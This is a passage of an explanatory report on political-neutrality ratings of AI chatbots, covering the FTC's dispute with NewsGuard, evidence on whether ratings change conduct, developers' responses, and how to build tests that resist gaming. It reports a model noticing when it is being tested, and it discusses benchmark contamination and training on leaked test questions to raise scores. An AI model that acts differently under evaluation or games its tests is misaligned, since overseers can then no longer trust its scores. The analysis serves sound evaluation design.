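The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, after three more advertising groups (Dentsu, WPP and Publicis) accepted similar restrictions. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, the groups can't consider a media business's political viewpoint when they buy advertising unless a client tells them to. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. According to a NewsGuard lawyer quoted in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from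 NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the judge saw no proof of irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments on 6 October. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the company had suffered. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

In August 2025 another judge in the same trial court, Sparkle Sooknanan, had blocked an FTC demand for records from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker quotes the ruling as describing "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The two decisions don't directly conflict, because Friedrich ruled on whether NewsGuard needed urgent protection, after the FTC had dropped its demand, and did not finally decide whether the FTC had retaliated.

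### Is a rating protected opinion?

Rated organisations can sue raters too. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025 and held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion, according to NewsGuard.

A defamation claim in the US generally requires a statement of fact that a court could find false. In a neutrality rating, the words a model produced are a fact, while the label "left-leaning" is largely a judgement. A rater that invented an answer could be in legal trouble, but one that labelled a real answer harshly would have a strong defence. Raters therefore have a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to publish their questions, answers and labels. However, the New York ruling is only one trial court's decision about one news site, and it does not settle whether the government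 may stop a rater's customers from using its scores.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, treated a disputed ranking as a statement of fact. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and some put Trump last. Bailey demanded internal documents in letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and suggested that the companies might have deceived consumers by promising facts and delivering biased answers.

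The companies can be held to their advertising, but no fact determines which president was best on antisemitism. One person might judge presidents by their support for Israel, another by their choice of associates and a third by the number of attacks on Jews during their terms. Each approach could produce a different ranking. The letter to Microsoft was particularly strange, because the website had recorded that Microsoft's chatbot declined to rank anyone.

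The chatbots were acting as raters in this case, but the website was also rating them. An official used the website's test to demand documents from four of the world's largest technology companies, even though the test had only one question. Neutrality raters should expect politicians to use their results the same way, even if the raters warn about small samples.

### When a rating decides a contract

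A government can deny a contract to a company that fails its test, which makes gaming far more valuable than when readers are free to ignore a newspaper's rating. In a hypothetical example, a developer's model scores 88 on a test, and each extra point brings in $50,000 of business from customers who read the rating. A trick that adds 2 points is worth $100,000. If the government then offers a $20 million contract to any model that scores at least 90, the same trick is worth over $20 million. The temptation to cheat is greatest just below the pass mark, because a developer whose model already scores 97 would get the contract without cheating.

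GSA has not published a pass mark for its test, which makes it harder for contractors to tune their models just to pass. But a contractor that doesn't know the standard may instead try to please the officials who apply it, for instance by making its model avoid any subject that might annoy them.

Control over the definition of neutrality also becomes more valuable. As an earlier section showed, Grok scores better than Claude on the Post's figures if only left-wing bias counts, and Claude scores better if both kinds count equally. An agency choosing between the two models could therefore change the winner by changing the definition, even if the models' answers stayed the same. If the agency kept its method secret, the losing company might never learn why it lost.

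Companies and campaigners therefore have good reason to lobby over the definition, and its changes since 2025 suggest that lobbying can work. DEI appeared in the executive order, disappeared from OMB's version of the principle, returned in GSA's first draft and disappeared again after contractors and others commented. GSA can rewrite the clause again, and a later administration could keep the right to test models but change what counts as ideological, for example by testing for scepticism about climate science instead of support for DEI.

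## Do ratings improve the conduct of those they rate?

Companies and restaurants sometimes behave better after a bad rating, mostly when the remedy is cheap. The evidence for this is weaker than the popularity of ratings suggests, and one of the most famous findings looks doubtful on re-examination. No experiments have tested the effect on AI models, and the only evidence comes from episodes in which a developer promised a more neutral model or reported a better score.

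### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that showed investors which companies to favour and which to avoid. They expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from it.

The rater, KLD, had recently expanded its coverage, so many companies were rated without asking to be. Those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that still had cheap improvements to make.

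The expansion makes this better evidence than a study of volunteers, but KLD gave poor ratings to companies with worse records rather than at random. Those companies had more to clean up and were probably already under pressure from regulators. The strong response in regulated industries could mean that ratings work best alongside a regulator, or that the regulator caused some of the response.

Favourable ratings can make companies' conduct worse. BYU Marriott (2022) describes a study of 379 companies in the 1990s, when KLD's ratings were new. Companies cut their charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD rated them highly for philanthropy. The researchers' explanation is that corporate giving was more controversial then, so some companies were unhappy to be praised for it. Their article *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022)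 concludes more broadly that favourable ratings led companies to do worse afterwards.

Some of that fall could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A company that earned its high mark in an unusually generous year would probably have given less the next year anyway. But if the researchers' explanation is right, it applies to neutrality too, because not everyone wants a neutral chatbot. For example, Gab sells its chatbot Arya to a right-wing audience and might not want an award for balance.

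### What ESG upgrades and downgrades change

Lott's theory of change, in which customers leave badly rated products and producers then improve them, has a close equivalent in finance. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) tests each step. It follows 3,665 listed American companies between 2013 and 2020, when MSCI changed their ratings 4,679 times. The researchers compared companies before and after a rating change, and used companies with unchanged ratings to control for wider trends.

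| Outcome over the next two years | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company held by ESG funds | 13.1% lower | 17.1% higher |
| Largest effect on share returns | −3.78% | +2.62% |
| Capital investment | No significant change | No significant change |
| Environmental practices | No improvement | Little change |
| Social practices | No improvement | No significant change |
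| Governance practices | Improved | Got worse |

The first two links held. Fund managers sold shares in downgraded companies, and the share prices suffered. The managers sold slowly, which suggests that they were following rules that set minimum ratings for their funds' holdings rather than reacting to news about the companies.

Companies mostly didn't improve their conduct, perhaps because the pressure from investors was so small. Funds with an explicit ESG objective owned only 0.03% of the average company, so a 13% reduction in their holdings amounted to about 4 shares in every 100,000. Other investors may also have reacted, but the researchers couldn't tell.

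Berg, Heeb and Kölbel think companies improved governance because it was the cheapest way to win back a rating. Changing a board's members costs much less than rebuilding a factory. That fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding about cheap improvements, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A company downgraded after a drop in its governance score would tend to recover anyway, and one upgraded after an unusually good score would tend to slip back.

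This explanation fits the upgrades better than the downgrades. Upgraded companies began with an average governance score of 6.19 out of 10, well above the overall average of 5.34, whereas downgraded companies began close to that average, at 5.22, though they could still have been recovering to their own earlier level. The environmental and social scores didn't recover after downgrades, which also counts against a purely statistical explanation. A more basic problem is that all three scores come from MSCI and feed into the rating itself. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel therefore caution against concluding that the rating caused the changes in practices.

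A company can also respond to the consequences of a rating without changing what it was rated on. When the ESG rater Sustainalytics changed its method, many ratings moved although the companies had done nothing different. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, found that companies whose ratings fell by one standard deviation more than others' lost about 1% of their share value a month for a while, largely because small investors relied on the ratings blindly. These companies responded by buying back their own shares.

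### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The most influential evidence that ratings improve conduct comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county ordered restaurants to display the result of their latest hygiene inspection as a letter grade in the window. The inspections were not new, but customers had rarely seen the results.

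Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, examined inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions from before and after the change. They report three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Revenue began to depend on hygiene. It had not varied with inspection scores before, but an A now brought in about 5% more than a B.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

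The raw average inspection score rose much further, from about 75% to 90% over three years. Crediting the grade cards with the whole rise would exaggerate their effect several times over.

The hospital data mattered most because generous marking by inspectors can't reduce illness. Higher scores alone don't prove that kitchens got cleaner, since inspectors may mark more generously when they know that a low score will drive customers away. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that in 61% of the policy debates it examined, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

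Ho and colleagues had meant to build on that finding. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. So they re-examined the effect of restaurant grades in Los Angeles, using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella cases going back to 1964.

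The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch, and peaked in 1994 and 1995. Egg producers then adopted strict safety rules, and cases fell across the region. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they saw the fall but not the rise before it. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, although the outbreak was largely confined to the south.

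Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants at all, yet its salmonella rate fell more sharply:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

As a placebo test, the researchers then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none had. The estimated drop in admissions was about 24%, nearly the same as the 27% estimated for Los Angeles in the new data. When Ho and colleagues used southern California as the comparison and corrected a restrictive assumption about how other digestive illnesses changed over time, the effect disappeared.

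Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion in a reply published under the same title, noting that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of southern California is not significant, but suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens at once. This spillover is a strained explanation for Orange County, where the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998 compared with 20% in Los Angeles. It also can't explain why cases in both places were falling before the grades existed, whereas the outbreak explains both facts.

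Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on inspection scores and revenue, and gave no reason to doubt them. But without the hospital evidence, lenient inspectors could again account for some of the rise in scores. The surgery report cards had a similar weakness, since the published death rates improved while sicker patients did worse.

A later project in San Francisco suggests that visible scores can affect both customers and restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with those for other restaurants. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants lowered intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second. Here too, the evidence of better hygiene comes from inspectors' scores rather than customers' health.

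### Does disagreement between raters weaken the response?

In theory, it should. Suppose a developer trains its model to decline to take sides. One rater raises its score by 10 points, while another, which counts this as unhelpful refusal, lowers it by 10. If 60% of buyers follow the first rater and 40% follow the second, the average change that buyers see is

$$(0.6\times10)-(0.4\times10)=2$$

points instead of 10, and the developer has much less reason to bother.

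Li (2026), in *Does ESG rating disagreement undermine ESG performance under mandatory disclosure?*, looked for this effect in 3,113 Chinese companies between 2018 and 2023. Li measured how widely seven raters disagreed about each company, then checked the company's score from an eighth rater the following year. More disagreement went with a lower score, but the difference was tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase went with a score 0.176% lower, or about 0.01 points for a typical company scoring 6 out of 10. The effect was clear only for governance scores. Because Li's outcome is also a rating, the study can't show whether companies behaved worse or the eighth rater marked them lower.

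*ESG Reporting Divergence* (Cheng, Lou and Yang, 2023) found that when American companies report on ESG differently from one another, raters disagree more and ESG funds' holdings depend less on the ratings. But disagreement matters less if most buyers follow the same rater. Of five major ESG ratings, only MSCI's helped to explain what American ESG funds held, so companies faced fairly consistent pressure despite the disagreement described earlier. No neutrality rater is that dominant, and a dominant rater's mistakes would do more damage.

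### What this implies for AI developers

AI developers can easily change a model's system instructions, which makes them more likely to respond to ratings. But it also suggests that they will begin with whatever is easiest to change, as companies seem to have done with governance.

Neutrality scores are much less visible than restaurant grades. Los Angeles diners saw the grade on the door as they decided whether to go in, while someone opening a chatbot would have to remember a newspaper article or look for a researcher's website to know its score. Before restaurants began posting grades in 1998, hygiene inspections had no effect on their revenue, though inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year. Neutrality ratings may likewise have no effect on AI companies' revenue now.

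### How Grok, Llama and ChatGPT changed

The clearest example of a developer answering an outside rater is from December 2023, when David Rozado gave xAI's new chatbot, Grok, the Political Compass Test and it scored on the left. Elon Musk replied publicly that the result exaggerated the problem, but that xAI was acting immediately to move Grok closer to neutral.

Later measurements of Grok are mixed. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, published by the New York Times in September 2025, analyzed how updates that summer had changed Grok's answers to a set of political questions. By July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. In the Washington Post's 2026 test, Grok 4.3 was often one-sided, but in both directions.

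So xAI did change Grok's politics, but moving a model to the right does not necessarily make it neutral. It is also unclear how much Rozado's test influenced the change. Musk had been complaining about "woke" AI since before Grok existed, and the 2025 updates came a year and a half after the promise.

Meta set out similar aims when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left on contested topics and that it wanted Llama to understand and explain both sides. By Meta's own measurements, Llama 4 refused to answer on such topics less than 2% of the time, down from 7% for the previous version, and gave strongly slanted answers half as often, at about the same rate as Grok.

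Seven months later, Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test and refused most often. The tests used different questions, so Llama 4 could have improved on its predecessor and still done badly. But a reader of Meta's announcement would not have expected that result. Meta presented the change as its own goal, though the comparison with Grok suggests that it also had competitors in mind.

OpenAI's reported 30% fall in bias from its earlier models to GPT-5 is better evidence of change in one respect, because OpenAI ran the same test on the old and new models, so a change in the questions can't explain the fall. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 was less biased than the earlier models when users asked emotionally charged questions. Charged liberal questions had biased its models' answers more than charged conservative ones.

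Outside results don't show a matching improvement. OpenAI's models came last in the user panel in spring 2025, before GPT-5 existed, and GPT-5.5 came last when the Post reused the panel's questions a year later. These rankings show that OpenAI's models didn't overtake their rivals, but not whether the models improved, because the two tests scored answers differently.

OpenAI attributes its work to its own principle of objectivity and mentions outside tests mainly to criticise them. It argues that multiple-choice questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test cover only a small part of how people use a chatbot. If outside raters influenced OpenAI at all, they may have prompted it to write a different test.

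### Anthropic's scores for successive models

Anthropic has published the longest series of reports on political bias in its own models. It says the series has covered every model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. It introduced the automated test that November.

| Published | Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 3–5% |
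| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3–5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | Not given | Not given |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Not given | Not given |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Within about 1 point of Sonnet 4.6 | Nearly twice Sonnet 4.6's rate | 4.7% |

The first two rows include figures from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

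Even-handedness scores have barely changed, partly because they started near the top of the scale, which also makes them a poor way to detect improvement from any cause. The Sonnet models gained 2 points, or 27 of the test's 1,350 pairs, between November and April. Refusal rates have not clearly fallen either. Sonnet 5's rate of 4.7% was the lowest of the three models compared in June, but it is near the top of the range for Claude models in 2025.

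The large change is in how often Claude acknowledges opposing views. The Post's criticism of one-sided answers that same month probably didn't cause it. Claude Opus 4.8, the model the Post tested, already acknowledged opposing views slightly more often than Sonnet 5 on Anthropic's measure, so the Opus model had improved before the Post's article appeared. Anthropic would have trained most of Sonnet 5 before then too.

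Comparing scores copied from successive announcements is risky, because the test changes. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic altered how the grader handled answers that appear partly outside the normal text, for instance in a separate document window. This slightly changed earlier models' scores. Anthropic handled this properly by retesting Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 under the new rules and leaving out Claude Fable 5, which it had not retested.

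The same document reports that Sonnet 5 remarked much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, and that its internal workings could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour so far, and did not look specifically at politics. But if later models recognise tests more easily, a rising score will be less reliable evidence that conduct has improved.

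### Why the episodes can't show what caused the changes

To know what a rating did, we would need to know how the model would have changed without it. Economists usually estimate this from a similar group that was not rated. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the rated group's scores before and after, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the unrated group's, the estimated effect is

$$(A_1-A_0)-(B_1-B_0)$$

Suppose rated models improve from 60 to 72 while unrated ones improve from 60 to 69. The rating then accounts for only 3 of the 12 points that rated models gained. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating, an assumption that failed in Los Angeles because of the salmonella outbreak.

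For AI there is no group $B$, because raters test all the leading models. Everything else that might make the developers of those models change also affects them all at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests in October and November 2025, a few months after the executive order on "woke AI". By then the developers had also read the academic literature, heard complaints from users and watched one another's announcements.

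The order of events sometimes rules out a cause. Anthropic began training Claude to avoid appearing liberal or conservative in early 2024, so neither the executive order nor the ratings of 2025 and 2026 can have started that work, though they might have led Anthropic to pursue it harder or publish more about it. Musk made his promise in direct response to Rozado's test, so the test very probably prompted it. That doesn't show whether Musk changed Grok more than he would have without the test.

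Developers also get most of their figures from their own tests and graders, so a higher score is weak evidence that outside criticism had any effect.

### Do users care enough to switch?

The user panel and the survey by Stray and colleagues found that people generally approve of neutral answers, but this doesn't show that they will choose a chatbot for its neutrality. A restaurant loses money when diners avoid it because of a B hygiene grade, which Jin and Leslie could see in tax records. There are no comparable figures on whether a chatbot loses users after a bad neutrality rating. A person may mildly prefer balance on politics and still choose a chatbot because it writes better code or came with their phone.

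The panel also made slant unusually easy to see by placing different models' answers side by side. Ordinary users can benefit from that comparison through ratings, but only if they see the ratings.

The reaction might not need to be large. If a chatbot had 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month and 5% of them left over a bad rating, the developer would lose $10 million a month. (These figures are invented, apart from the 5%, which is the revenue gap between restaurants graded A and those graded B.) That sum would easily pay for new system instructions and probably for a good deal of retraining. If only one user in 10,000 left, the loss would be $20,000 a month, and the developer would have little reason to do anything.

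A researcher could measure the reaction by adapting the Yelp project. A website that offers several chatbots could show neutrality scores to a random half of its visitors. It could then compare which chatbots the two halves chose and were still using a month later, and check whether visitors moved towards the neutral models or towards those that shared their politics.

### A study that could settle it

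A rater could test whether publication changes models by randomly choosing which results to publish first. Suppose it tests eight developers' models on 150 political topics. It publishes the results for 75 randomly chosen topics at once and holds back the rest for six months. Then it retests every model on all 150 topics without warning. An election, a new executive order or regression to the mean would affect both halves alike. If models improved by 8 points on the published topics and 3 on the others, publication would account for about 5 of the 8 points.

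Randomising topics is more informative than randomising developers because there are few leading developers. With eight developers, there are only 70 ways to choose which four are rated. If ratings had no effect, all four rated developers would still improve more than all four unrated ones one time in 70, and any less perfect result would be hard to distinguish from luck.

The retest should include both the original questions and new ones on the same topics, so that the rater can tell what kind of improvement it has found. The gains below are invented.

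| What the developer did | Original questions, published topics | New questions, published topics | Topics held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the published questions | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Worked on the published topics | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Made the model more neutral overall | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The last row shows a weakness in the design. If a developer responded by rewriting its system instructions, it might improve equally on every topic, and comparing topics would then show no effect. The rater could partly solve this by also publishing each developer's results on a different date. If Google's models improved soon after Google's date and xAI's soon after xAI's, a general trend would be an unlikely explanation. One round with eight developers would not be conclusive, but the rater could repeat it with later models.

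A rater would need roughly 1,600 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of balanced answers. It would need more in practice, since answers on the same topic tend to resemble each other, but this is manageable, as Bruinsma and colleagues collected far more for a single study. The rater would also have to keep the same grader throughout, or regrade the old answers whenever it changed graders, as Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 5 shows.

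Finding a rater willing to wait would be harder. A newspaper that discovered a serious bias would want to print it, and readers could fairly complain if it held the story for six months. A university could wait more easily, particularly if it announced the schedule in advance. Economists have already run a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India (described in a later section), so the idea is not far-fetched.

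Until someone runs such a study, changes in raters' methods offer a rougher test. When Sustainalytics changed its method, companies' ratings moved for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If a neutrality rater changed how it counted refusals, some models would drop in its ranking even though their answers were the same. Researchers could then check whether the developers of those models changed them more than other developers changed theirs over the following months. They would learn whether developers respond to a score, but would still have to test the models separately to find out whether the response helped users.

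## How should a neutrality test be built so that it is hard to game?

A rater can't stop developers from trying to raise their scores, but it can try to build a test on which the easiest way to score well is to make the model more neutral. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the cases of teachers, borrowers and law schools. Their results suggest what to measure, how heavily to weight it and how much to announce beforehand, though each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers.

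### Why a narrow test does harm

When an employer pays for one part of a job, employees have a reason to neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. *Teacher Incentives* (2010) reports that when a programme in Kenya rewarded teachers for their students' results on certain exams, students did better on those exams but not on others. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but they didn't attend more often or set more homework.

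A neutrality rater faces the same problem. Say a week of a developer's work can improve either a model's answers to single questions or its behaviour in long conversations, but not both. If the score covers only single questions, the developer has no reason to work on conversations. If it covers both, the developer will still work only on whichever earns more points per week. To get work on both, the rater needs

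$$w_1g_1=w_2g_2$$

where $w$ is the weight on each behaviour and $g$ is the improvement a week's work brings. If a week adds 4 points to single answers but only 1 point to conversations, conversations need 80% of the weight.

The rater would have to know these costs, which probably differ between companies. When an employer can't measure part of a job at all, it may do best to reward the rest only weakly, which helps explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. By the same reasoning, a narrow neutrality test may do little harm when it is used to inform readers, but much more when a large contract depends on it.

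Gaming is less of a problem when the same training improves several behaviours at once. Phan and colleagues trained their model on prompts quite different from Anthropic's, and its score on Anthropic's test still rose.

### Give less weight to what is easy to game

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a decision should depend on a measure that people can manipulate. Applied to AI, the measure $x$ might be how often a model mentions opposing views:

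$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is what the measure would show without gaming, which is what the rater wants to know. The developer's skill at gaming is $\gamma$, and the ease of manipulating the measure is $m$. The rater gives the measure a weight $\beta$, and more weight leads to more gaming.

In the numerical example, $m$ is 1, and true quality and gaming skill are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If the rater subtracts the average amount of gaming, the average squared error of the rating is $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$. The first term is the error from making too little use of the measure, and the second is the noise from gaming.

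| How the rater sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the measure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A rater who doesn't account for gaming does no better than one who ignores the measure. Most of the improvement comes from accounting for it, and committing to a fixed weight on the measure adds a little more. That commitment is hard to keep. At a weight of 0.59, developers game less and the measure becomes more reliable, so the rater would be tempted to raise the weight to 0.74, which would bring the gaming back.

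The result fails if all developers game equally well, since the rater can then subtract the same amount from everyone. It can also reverse if the rater values the changes developers make in response to the test. Frankel and Kartik treat those changes as worthless manipulation, whereas a rater who wants better models hopes that some of them are real improvements. A rater can reasonably put little weight on how often a model writes "however", but shouldn't discount the quality of its counterarguments merely because developers are working on them.

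Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the idea to several measures. In one example, two measures are equally informative, but companies' ability to game the second varies twice as much. Without gaming, each would get a weight of 0.33. Solving Ball's equations gives weights of 0.35 and 0.27 for the best combined score. A reader who saw the two results separately would use 0.34 and 0.28. This relies slightly too much on the second measure, which encourages companies to game it more.

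For neutrality, publishing a profile of separate results is better than publishing one combined score and hiding its parts, even if the profile is a little easier to game. Taken literally, Ball's argument favors hiding the parts, but in this example that reduces the average squared error by less than 0.2%. Ball also assumes that everyone wants to know the same thing, while people disagree about whether neutrality means giving equal help, presenting both sides in every answer or something else.

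### How much to announce in advance

A rater that can't test everything must decide whether to announce what it will test. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares this choice to deterring drivers from speeding and finds that the better option depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are.

Suppose a rater can test only 20 of 100 political topics, and a developer gains $10,000 for each tested topic on which its model does well. If the rater keeps its choice of topics secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being tested, so fixing one is worth $2,000 to the developer on average.

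| Cost of fixing a topic | Topics fixed if the rater announces the 20 | Topics fixed if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 0 |

Keeping the tested topics secret works better when developers can improve with little effort, and announcing them works better when improvement takes a lot of effort. The example assumes that developers actually improve on the topics. If the rater announced the exact questions, developers could train on those instead, so announcing only the topics is safer. A rater that can test all 100 topics has no need to hide them.

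A rater can also leave those it rates uncertain about the weights. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus an exam would cover. The paper also describes how law schools exploited the published formula behind the U.S. News rankings, for instance by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. U.S. News responded by signalling that it would reveal less.

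Uncertain weights could help. Suppose a developer has ten weeks, and each week of work adds either 1.1 points to its score on single answers or 1 point to its score on long conversations. If the rater announces weights of 80% on single answers and 20% on long conversations, the developer spends all ten weeks on single answers. If the rater instead says it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which behaviour gets the 80%, the same plan earns either 8.8 points or 2.2, an average of 5.5. Splitting the time equally earns 5.4 or 5.1, an average of 5.25. A cautious developer will split its time to avoid the risk of scoring only 2.2.

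Hiding the weights doesn't help with developers that care only about their average score, and Ball finds the same for random weights. It is unclear how cautious AI developers are about ratings, though one humiliating headline might well hurt them more than a good one would help. Ederer and colleagues show that announced weights are also better if the rater already knows which task each company finds easier, or doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. Ball points out that secrecy could even make the score less accurate, because companies might guess differently about a hidden rule and so game it to different degrees.

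### Keep some questions secret and replace them often

Developers train models on so much internet text that a published test can end up in the training data by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 tests and reported that some base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that the researchers had not shown them. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

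Two other papers indicate how much leaked questions can raise scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M, 2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, with six older models. It found contamination in 13.8% of the questions and estimated that this raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment with an unpublished copy of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in which accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models. Even the smaller effect could change the order of the leading models in Anthropic's neutrality test.

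A model can memorise the correct answers to these tests. Political essays have no answer key, so leaked questions may help a model less there. But Anthropic's grading instructions are public too, and a developer could use them to train a model on the leaked questions.

A rater can look for this by publishing half of its questions and keeping the other half secret. The figures below are invented.

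| | Public half | Secret half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 91% | 6 points |
| Average of the other models | 94% | 92% | 2 points |

The secret half seems slightly harder for everyone, so only the extra 4 points of A's gap are suspicious. With 400 questions in each half, those points are probably not due to chance. They don't show that A's developer cheated, since the questions could have entered the training data by accident.

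Training on new questions of the same kind, as in the Llama experiment described earlier, would raise scores on both halves equally and leave no gap between them. The secret half should therefore include some kinds of task that the public half doesn't.

Secret questions also don't stay secret for long. A developer can record every question that reaches its model, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs that AI agents had recalled hidden tests. So the rater needs to replace its questions regularly, which costs money and makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model's score falls from 94% to 90%, the model may have got worse or the new questions may be harder. Retesting a few older models on the new questions would help the rater tell which.

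### Test the model that people use

Varying the questioner, the language and the length of the conversation makes a test harder to recognise and stops a developer from fixing only the version that raters use. The questioner matters because models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, the two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, changed their answers for a Republican questioner more than the other models did, so raters shouldn't assume that better reasoning will remove this tendency.

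If a test covers every combination of three kinds of questioner, five languages and two lengths, each question has 30 versions, and 400 questions become 12,000 conversations. A rater could instead draw one version of each question at random. That would take only 400 conversations, but would leave about 133 for each kind of questioner and only 13 for each exact combination. This is enough for a good overall average and a rough comparison of questioners, but not for a claim about, for example, how a model treats Republicans who write in Thai.

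Prompts from real use have a similar advantage, because a model that handles them well is doing what its users need. Using them would also address Anthropic's complaint that the Post's test doesn't reflect how most people use its products. But people's political conversations are private, the developers hold most of them, and volunteers who share theirs may differ from other users. A real request also rarely comes with a matching one from the other political side, so the rater would have to write one.

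The rater should test the public product through ordinary accounts, without notice. The developer then can't supply a specially prepared version, and the results include the effects of the system instructions and web search that users get. But developers can change a public product during a test, after which nobody can repeat the test. If the rater also ran the same questions on a fixed version of the model, outsiders could check those results, and a large difference between the two sets would be worth investigating.

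### Use several graders and include settled facts

A developer that tunes its model to one grader's standards gains less if the test also uses graders with different standards. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four AI models judge articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, but all four graders, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

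Agreement among graders about which of two sources is more biased is therefore stronger evidence than one grader's percentage, which means little by itself, though the graders could still share a bias. The study took its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but when the researchers removed the definition for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

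AI graders that share a bias can all agree and still be wrong, so the rater also needs human graders. It could ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to grade a random sample of the answers, and could publish each group's marks separately so that readers can see if, for example, Republicans notice a slant that Democrats and the AI graders miss. Having people grade every answer would be too expensive, but grading a few hundred would reveal a large problem.

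A test that rewards only balance encourages false balance. Including questions with well-established answers can prevent this. Suppose a test has 80 questions about values and 20 about facts, and a model gives both sides equal weight every time. It scores 100% on values and 0% on facts. Its overall score across the 100 questions would be 80%, which would obscure its failure on facts, so the rater should publish the two results separately.

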